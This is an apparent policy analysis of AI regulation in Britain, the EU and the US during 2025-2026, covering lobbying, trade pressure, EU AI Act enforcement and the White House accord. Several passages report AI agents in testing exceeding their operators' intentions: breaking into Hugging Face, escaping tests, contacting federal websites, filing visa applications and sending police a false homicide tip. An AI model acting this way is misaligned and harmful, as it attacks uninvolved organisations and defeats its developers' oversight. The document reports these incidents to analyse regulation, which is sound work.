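Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration is weak evidence of American influence, because the declaration was non-binding and many safety researchers also thought it lacked substance. Renaming the institute changed less than it seemed to, since the institute kept testing models for dangerous capabilities. The government's handling of the bill is stronger evidence, because a law about the security risks of a few powerful models would have suited the institute's new focus well.

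### American money and the British economy

Ministers had meanwhile made AI central to their plans for growth. In January 2025 they adopted an action plan by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was advising the prime minister. A year later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) that 38 of the plan's 50 commitments had been met, and it set the goal of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. Davé noted in *AI Report Card Update!* (2026) that the commitments had never included stronger AI legislation. Her law firm suspects a "Washington effect", in which American caution about new laws discourages other governments from passing them.

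During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the British and American governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal, and American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain. If they spend it over four years, that is nearly £8 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of British GDP. The $700 billion that large technology companies planned to spend on data centers in 2026 is about 2 percent of American GDP, although some of that spending is abroad. Britain depends much less on existing AI investment than the United States does, so dependence on AI investment for growth can explain British policy only if it includes the investment ministers hope to attract.

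Holding back on AI regulation also gave Britain little security in its dealings with Washington. In December 2025 Washington suspended the technology deal, reportedly out of frustration with Britain's digital services tax and food standards, even though Britain's AI bill had by then been on hold for most of a year.

### Ministers' reasons for waiting

AI Minister Kanishka Narayan has mainly argued that regulators should deal with AI where people use it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer from February 2026, Narayan (2026) applied this to "the vast majority of AI systems". This is sensible for a tool that reads X-rays, because a health regulator knows what harm a mistake would do. But it doesn't help with a model that attacks another company while its developer is still testing it, before it has any users.

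Narayan (2026) told Parliament on September 7, in the statement *Artificial intelligence update*, that agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had gone beyond what their operators intended. The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every five months. The government still didn't announce a frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, along with a single AI regulator. The deadline for the government's reply passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

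Ministers also value the access to AI models that the voluntary system gives them. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, Narayan told Reuters in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He said he would consider legislation if the arrangement stopped protecting the public. But companies can withdraw access they grant voluntarily, which gives ministers a reason not to annoy them. The Labour MP who spoke to the BBC had raised this worry.

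Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds called Britain's position "a difficult situation" because frontier technology mostly comes from the United States and China, according to LBC's *UK will 'heed the warnings' about AI risks*. A country that imports its AI has little leverage over developers beyond threatening to close its market. A developer that earned a yearly profit of £2 per resident would make £138 million in Britain, which has about 69 million people, and £900 million in the EU, which has about 450 million. If complying with a strict law cost £200 million a year in each market, the developer would comply in the EU and leave Britain.

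This argument works only against expensive rules. Illinois, with less than a fifth of Britain's population, has required audits of frontier developers. A British law that copied EU duties would also cost companies little extra, because they would already have done most of the work to comply with EU law.

In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that ministers had also rejected a power to switch off a model in an emergency.

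The strictest proposal came from Labour backbencher Alex Sobel, who introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that can seriously damage British security by neutralizing or evading the authorities. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It had no government support, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without it.

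### A new prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026, which provides a small test of whether Starmer's personal enthusiasm for AI explained the delay. At a House of Commons committee hearing that July, the chair cited a Financial Times report that Burnham's team was acutely concerned about a US-centric model of "unfettered tech boosterism".

Burnham has sounded more alarmed. He told senior MPs at the end of November that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a dangerous tipping point. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under the compact, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In the meantime, he asked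 companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help.

These are much the same duties that Illinois wrote into law, but Burnham is seeking them by international agreement. A few months is too short to pass a major law, so the absence of one doesn't prove that something is stopping him, but it does suggest that a prime minister's fear of AI isn't enough to produce quick legislation. His government also wants to reduce its dependence on others. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Narayan says Britain can't rely entirely on technology built overseas, and the plan pays for chip design and a biosecurity laboratory. If the plan works, later governments will have more freedom to regulate American companies, though they may then want to protect British ones.

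### Who lobbies in London

Lobbying could explain the missing bill, but Britain's disclosure rules make this hard to check. The statutory register covers consultants who lobby for clients, not companies' own staff, and it doesn't show how much anyone spends. Ministers publish lists of their meetings, usually with only a few words about the subject.

The British government's visible relationships with the AI industry are close. In 2025 it signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies its promised bill would have covered. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, has given or pledged more than £250 million to the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank with good access to Labour ministers, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that Meta and Microsoft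 executives favored more harmonized global standards when they appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. Companies may sincerely want a single standard, but waiting for a global one can delay national regulation for a long time.

The best reporting suggests that ministers stopped the bill to please Washington and attract investment, and none of the evidence above shows that a company did. But American officials were defending American companies, so the companies may have gained by lobbying in Washington what they would otherwise have had to lobby for in London.

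### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

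Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law, so the European rules reach smaller models. Their developers must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control
- report serious incidents
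- protect the model against theft and tampering.

A developer doesn't need permission to release a model. But Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model with access to the source code, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, can thus halt sales, a power no American state has.

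The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, that is €600 million, about two hundred times the highest penalty in Illinois. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent, Alphabet, above €9 billion.

### Lobbying over the code of practice

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Companies don't have to sign the code, but it gives them a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly a thousand participants.

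Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, found that the drafters held dedicated workshops with model developers, while most civil society groups had far fewer chances to speak. The code's third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks developers had to assess to a list of risks they could choose to consider. In April 2025, the US government wrote to the Commission to criticize the code.

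Companies still didn't get everything they wanted. Under the final code, developers are expected to use outside evaluators in most cases and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and duties that went beyond the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, and Elon Musk's company accepted only the safety and security chapter, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta must still comply with the law, and Christoph expects it to face more requests for information than companies that signed.

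Corporate Europe Observatory calculated in 2025 that technology companies were spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions. Meta spent the most, at €10 million.

European companies have lobbied as well. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models while Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha were pressing for lighter ones. In July 2025 more than 40 European business leaders, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the rules for general-purpose models, due the following month, and the rules for high-risk uses of AI, due a year later.

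### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

By then, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had given the companies a powerful argument. In his September 2024 report on competitiveness, he warned that Europe was falling behind the United States, partly because it had too little investment and too many overlapping rules for technology. A year later he said the EU should pause the next stage of the AI Act, covering high-risk uses, until it understood the drawbacks. He was much less critical of the rules for general-purpose models, which he thought the code had helped to clarify.

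The Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025 and in force since July 2026, followed Draghi's distinction closely. It postponed the high-risk rules but kept the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification | August 2026 | December 2027 |
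| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | No change |

The official reason for the long delays was that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* also points to growing pressure from businesses and lobby groups and a wish to keep Europe competitive with the United States. All three explanations could be true. Missing standards are a real problem for a hospital that has to prove its software complies, but a company that would prefer no rule can also use them as a convenient argument for delay.

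The simplest version of the lobbying explanation predicts the reverse of what happened. The duties on general-purpose models fall on a few very rich companies, which should find it easy to organize. The rules on high-risk systems affect thousands of banks, employers and manufacturers. Yet only the larger group got a delay, of at least a year. One likely reason is that the larger group is mostly European. Many of its members also build products on American models, and the AI Act obliges the models' developers to give them technical information, so they had less reason to lobby for a delay for OpenAI than for themselves.

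### Trade threats from Washington

The Trump administration began pressing the EU over its digital laws within weeks of taking office. In February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum that raised the prospect of tariffs on governments whose digital taxes and rules hurt American companies. In August, he threatened more tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries that kept such rules. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the EU could get lower steel and aluminum tariffs if it changed its digital rules. In December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed those rules, from the United States.

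Most of these complaints were about digital taxes, online speech and competition law. When the Commission announced an €890 million competition fine for Google in July 2026, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reports. A European official could reasonably expect the same reaction to a fine for OpenAI.

It is hard to tell how much the threats achieved. In February 2025, the same week that Vance criticized European regulation in Paris, the Commission dropped a proposed AI liability law that would have made it easier for victims of AI systems to sue. The Commission said governments were unlikely to agree on it, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, denied that Washington was behind the turn toward lighter rules. The Omnibus proposal came out five days before Lutnick's steel offer, so the offer can't have caused it, although earlier threats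 might have. The EU also kept the rules that bear hardest on American AI companies, which we would expect it to have weakened if American pressure were decisive.

### Four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and the Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The Commission required more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data to provide them and explain how they were complying with EU copyright rules. It also asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release.

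OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that both had already voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' attacks on other organizations, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On November 6 the office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This seriously weakens any system that relies on developers to report incidents.

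The replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not fined a frontier developer or ordered a model off the market under these powers.

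A case against either company would face a legal difficulty, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argued that the law applies if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, as in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents could show the companies had failed to assess risks during internal research. This seems stronger, because the law requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks from development as well as use. But a company could answer that the duty doesn't cover a model it has never released.

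Enforcement may also be too slow. The Commission opened its first case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. If an AI case took as long, and the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, that length would grow about 28-fold before the Commission decided the case. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on its safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff.

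According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. She has the legal power to act on that view. The US government has no comparable statute, but it took two of Anthropic's models offline within a day.

### What three cases can establish

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
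|---|---|---|---|
| Election money | Super PACs can spend without limit | Legal caps on campaign spending by parties and outside groups | National rules vary; voters don't directly elect the Commission |
| Lobbying | Heavy, with federal spending on record | Close ties to ministers; spending mostly hidden | Heavy, with estimated spending on a public register |
| Dependence on AI investment | High | Low so far, but ministers hope for much more | Low so far, but leaders fear falling behind |
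| Exposure to US pressure | Not applicable, though the White House presses the states | High, with a small market to bargain with | High, with a large market and a joint trade policy |
| Binding rules for frontier developers | State laws, no federal statute | None written for them | Risk assessment, testing and incident reports; power to withdraw models |

Britain has no frontier AI law, even though it limits an outside group's spending on a national campaign to less than £1 million, compared with the $8.15 million that Think Big spent against Alex Bores in one primary. Britain's case shows that weak restraint doesn't require super PACs, a large domestic AI industry or a close race with China. The EU shows that a government can keep binding rules for AI developers even when it is under American pressure and worried about growth.

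Three cases are far too few to measure how much each pressure matters. Britain and the EU differ in market size, disclosure rules and institutions, and any of these differences could explain why only the EU has a law, as could timing. The EU approved the AI Act in May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office, while Labour first promised its bill that summer. Keeping a law is usually easier than passing one, particularly in the EU, where a repeal would need the support of most member states and the European Parliament. Inertia isn't a complete explanation, though, because the EU adopted the Omnibus in only about eight months and could have used it to postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

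The cases also affect one another, which comparative researchers call Galton's problem. The Victorian statistician Francis Galton pointed out that societies may share a custom because one copied it from another, in which case they don't count as separate evidence. If British ministers shelved their bill to please the US government, Britain's weak rules are partly a result of whatever made that government permissive. Super PACs could then have influenced British policy without spending money in Britain, by helping to elect or frighten the American politicians whose objections worried British ministers.

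The Commission's decision on whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic will be more informative than comparing existing laws. If it does and Trump threatens tariffs, internal documents and the order of events could show whether officials changed their approach because of the threat, the companies' legal arguments or the evidence about the models.

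## The federal response to the AI security incidents of 2026

The attacks by AI agents led the European Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic, and also caused alarm in Washington, where no federal safety law applied to either company. By September, some AI executives were asking for national rules or a slower pace. The Trump administration responded with a voluntary accord, a consumer protection inquiry and a task force. By early December, none of these had stopped or delayed a model.

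### When disasters lead to regulation

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden and fairly rare. They do harm or suggest that worse harm could follow, and the harm falls mainly on one place or group. The public learns of them at about the same time as officials do, so the companies and agencies that usually manage the issue have no time to prepare their version of the story.

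Such an event can draw attention to a problem without producing a law. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing over oil spill liability for more than a decade, and environmental groups knew what they wanted. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. Hurricanes often did much more damage, but Birkland found few organized groups pressing for stronger preventive rules, so Congress mostly discussed relief for victims.

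American drug regulation developed in a similar way. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and it passed one the year after the deaths. The law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could sell it if the government didn't object in time. Congress didn't make them wait for approval until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad.

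Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put less weight on single events. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argued that policy usually changes very little for long periods and then changes abruptly. In the quiet periods, a small circle of officials and firms controls policy. This control, which they called a policy monopoly, depends on a favorable public image of the industry and on keeping decisions in a friendly institution. Opponents can break the monopoly by changing the image or by taking the issue to a different institution, such as a court.

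Nuclear power was one of their main examples. Years before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, press coverage had turned critical, and courts and state governments had become involved. The accident sped up a decline that had already begun.

These theories suggest that AI incidents should lead governments to restrain developers if the harm is visible, advocates have a proposal ready, and the officials who favor the industry lose control of the issue.

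### The clearance plan of May 2026

In early May 2026, previews of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model raised fears that attackers could exploit software flaws much faster. According to The National Law Review, the administration considered requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Such a requirement would have been a form of licensing, which no American government has imposed on AI developers.

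The administration dropped the plan within the month. The executive order that Trump signed on June 2 made early government access to models voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing. When Hassett made his comparison, a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was already signing voluntary testing agreements with developers, so officials had an easier option.

Mythos had alarmed officials because of what it might do, and there were no victims whose stories could keep attention on the issue. The clearance plan shows that senior officials were willing to discuss licensing in public, so ideology evidently didn't rule it out from the start. But over several weeks, companies could argue against the plan and White House officials could consider its effects on growth and competition with China. We can't tell from the dates alone which of these mattered.

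### Companies and employees ask for intervention

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several federal websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The company said the models had read only public information and hadn't compromised the sites. The next month, one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

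On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. Keith quotes his warning that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Employees of AI companies also called for government intervention, Engadget notes.

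OpenAI asked for binding rules. But according to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators without waiting for a law, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Coordinating privately is much harder. Competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. OpenAI had just delayed its newest model over safety concerns, so it was already accepting a disadvantage that its rivals could avoid. A company in that position has a selfish reason to want a rule that binds everyone, even if it also sincerely fears the technology.

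Trump rejected the requests. In September he called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX" (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he wrote that he would "only encourage AI", and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to" (The Indian Express, *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*).

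Relying on law enforcement means acting after the harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained why this works poorly when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer has $50 billion in assets. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected liability is at most $50 million. If it considers only its own losses, it will spend at most $50 million to prevent the disaster, although spending up to $1 billion would be worthwhile for society.

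### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump met AI executives at the White House. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight:

- controls to monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, and to keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
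- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Companies choose their own auditors, and the accord sets no common method for testing models. When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

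The signatories allowed that governments might eventually have reason to make the four layers legally binding, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That is much weaker than OpenAI's request three weeks earlier. OpenAI may have accepted the weaker wording because nothing stronger was on offer, or because it had never privately insisted on a law.

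Even a voluntary public promise can have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It could make a similar case against an AI company that falsely told customers it had independent audits. But it would have little basis for a case against a company that hired a lenient auditor and described the arrangement accurately.

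### The FTC inquiry

The day after the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC also asked for marketing materials, according to Engadget.

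The FTC had taken the first steps in its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, a person with knowledge of the inquiry told the New York Times, whose article The Indian Express republished. The incidents therefore didn't start the inquiry, though they may have widened it or sped it up.

The FTC's demands are the firmest federal action of the autumn against the developers because they are binding. They work like a one-time disclosure duty. A company must answer but can keep training and releasing models in the meantime.

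The inquiry could lead to stronger restraint. The FTC can seek an order that requires a company to change its practices, and it has sometimes made companies delete algorithms. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models built with its users' pictures. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It has to obtain an order first and then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

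The law also doesn't fit escaped agents well. To prove a practice unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and that its benefits don't outweigh the injury. But the victim of the July attack was another technology company. A deception case might be easier if OpenAI or Anthropic had exaggerated its safeguards to customers.

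FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson favors holding AI companies liable for harm their products cause. But he has said that if a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. This comparison fits a criminal who uses a chatbot better than it fits an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, the comparison supports a reassuring image of AI as an ordinary product that existing law can handle.

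### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Trump asked them to keep America in the lead and to report within 120 days on AI's risks, its opportunities and the federal government's role. They are also reviewing how companies report breaches and other incidents and how the government could respond better with its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

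The task force acted within days. After the State Department said that an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders told AI companies to report rogue behavior and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

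A presidential task force can't create a new legal duty by issuing a warning, so a developer could probably ignore this one without breaking a federal law. But that would be unwise, because the task force's members run agencies with power over developers. Ferguson's FTC can demand documents, Michael's department buys AI systems, and the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could use export controls to take a company's models offline.

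On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which made its report due 120 days later, around February 12, 2027. It also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the study's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last subject covers the problem that the summer's attacks had revealed. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of incidents. Stan reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

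The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. It coordinates investigations and prosecutions that involve AI, and advises on legislation that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. The article points out that this could slow cases and give companies' lawyers another place to make their arguments. The memo that created the task force mostly covers criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI, and barely covers developers who lose control of their own models.

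On December 3, officials and the six signatories agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim to" have board committees review their compliance by that January date. Illinois won't require audits until 2028, so the accord could put auditors into these companies a year sooner, but it sets no penalty for missing these dates.

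| Federal measure in 2026 | Effect on developers | Degree of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance plan (May) | Would have needed permission to release some models | Licensing, but never adopted |
| Executive Order 14409 (June) | May give the government early access to models | Voluntary |
| Export control directive (June) | Anthropic had to disable two models | Power to halt, used for less than three weeks |
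| White House accord (September) and its deadlines (December) | Promised internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| FTC inquiry (confirmed in September) | OpenAI and Anthropic must hand over documents | Binding disclosure for one inquiry |
| Super Intelligence Force's warning (October) | Told to report and fix rogue behavior | Pressure, with no new legal duty |
| Justice Department task force (November) | Must obey the laws that already applied | None added |

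The federal government therefore restrained AI developers most in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents of the summer and autumn led to more meetings, promises and demands for information, but no new limit on what a developer may release.

### Why the incidents did not produce a law

The incidents met some of Birkland's conditions. They were sudden, and they suggested that worse could follow. Advocates had a proposal ready, the FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July. The public was also receptive. In an AP-NORC poll cited by CBS News, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast.

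The incidents caused no known deaths, and their main victims were organizations whose losses are hard to picture. Hugging Face, for example, is an AI company, and it had no large group of injured customers who could testify at a hearing. Companies also often learned of an incident first, so they could investigate it and prepare an explanation before the public heard. Disclosure by a company still reveals the problem, but it gives the company more control over the story than Exxon had when its oil washed up on beaches.

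The incidents brought more institutions into AI policy. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Federal responsibility also spread to the FTC and the intelligence director. Baumgartner and Jones would expect this to weaken a policy monopoly, but most of the new federal participants answer to the same president. The Indian Express notes that Ferguson has aligned the FTC with Trump's priorities. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) quotes Clayton as telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The state attorneys general are more independent, but a consumer protection suit is a slow way to make safety rules.

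It is also too soon to say that the incidents failed as focusing events. The Exxon Valdez law was enacted 17 months after the spill, and by early December only about five months had passed since the July breach. The incidents did show that the president could deflect the immediate pressure with measures that didn't need Congress.

### What the companies' requests reveal about lobbying

If industry lobbying were the only obstacle to restraint, that obstacle should have weakened when OpenAI and Anthropic asked for restraint. Instead, Trump dismissed the danger and arranged a voluntary accord. This counts against the simplest version of the lobbying explanation, although what a company requests in public isn't always what it most wants.

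OpenAI may have wanted national rules mainly because they could replace state ones. It had objected to California's first bill, arguing that rules for frontier models should be federal, and in 2025 it had asked the White House for relief from state laws. This motive could well explain OpenAI's request, but it doesn't explain why Washington refused, since the White House also wanted to override state laws. A government that simply did what its leading companies asked would have given OpenAI national rules whatever the company's motives.

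The idea that large firms wanted protection from smaller rivals has the same problem. Mandatory audits could have burdened those rivals, but the voluntary accord puts no duties on companies that didn't sign it, so large firms didn't get that protection even if they wanted it.

A better defense of the lobbying explanation is that the requests cost developers little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a national law would cost a developer $100 million, and that the developer's public support raises the law's chance of passing from 1 percent to 3 percent. The expected cost of that support is $2 million, and the developer may gain more than that in goodwill from employees and customers. If its support raised the chance from 40 to 60 percent, the expected cost would be $20 million. A company's endorsement of a law that the president has already dismissed is therefore weak evidence of how it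 would behave if the law were about to pass.

To settle this, we would need to know what lobbyists requested in private. If OpenAI's lobbyists spent September asking senators to vote for binding rules, the refusal would be strong evidence against the lobbying explanation. The explanation would remain plausible if they asked for delay instead.

The industry was also divided. Brockman, whose donation helped launch a super PAC that campaigns for light regulation, represented OpenAI at the White House while the company was publicly asking for mandatory rules. Nvidia earns more when developers buy more chips, so it has little reason to want a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta praised the accord as "a significant positive step". A president could therefore choose the companies he agreed with and still say he had listened to the industry.

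If the lobbying explanation is right, a split in the industry should make restraint easier, because the companies are no longer united. The split of September 2026 didn't have that effect. One reason may be that the law stays as it is unless someone changes it, so a president who wants no new rules doesn't have to win an argument. A few well-connected opponents can then matter more than several companies asking for a law.

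Trump's own views explain the sequence better. He resisted slowing AI before and after the companies spoke, and he repeatedly linked AI to national strength and wealth. In November he said he was "100 percent in favor" of superintelligence and promised to work with states that wanted to become "RICH", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). These statements fit both rivalry with China and dependence on growth, which are hard to separate. Earlier lobbying may also have helped form his views.

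His administration was also much firmer when it saw a direct threat to the state. In June it cut off access to two Anthropic models to keep foreigners from using them, and in October it warned the whole industry after a model submitted visa applications to the State Department. In July it had issued no comparable order after an attack on a private company. Officials who cared only about growth would have had less reason to take either step. Fear of foreign access explains the June directive well, but the October warning also reflected a more ordinary wish to keep AI systems out of government business.

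Trump generally opposed rules, but he was open to moderate ones after the November meeting with Xi. At a meeting with the companies two weeks later, his officials set deadlines for the voluntary accord. According to CNA's report, the White House statement on that meeting proposed no legislation.

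## The November 2026 elections and the new Congress

On November 3, 2026, a month before the White House set deadlines for its voluntary accord, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. Many of the winners had campaigned against data centers or the AI industry. Their victories raise the possibility that public opinion will outweigh lobbying, election money, the need for growth and the fear of China. For that to happen, voters would have to care about frontier models in particular, and Congress would need enough votes to override a Trump veto.

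### Opinion and attention before the election

Most Americans worried about AI long before it affected many votes. In August 2023 Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 38 percent eight months earlier, soon after ChatGPT came out. The figure then stayed about level while governments turned away from safety, and was 50 percent in June 2025.

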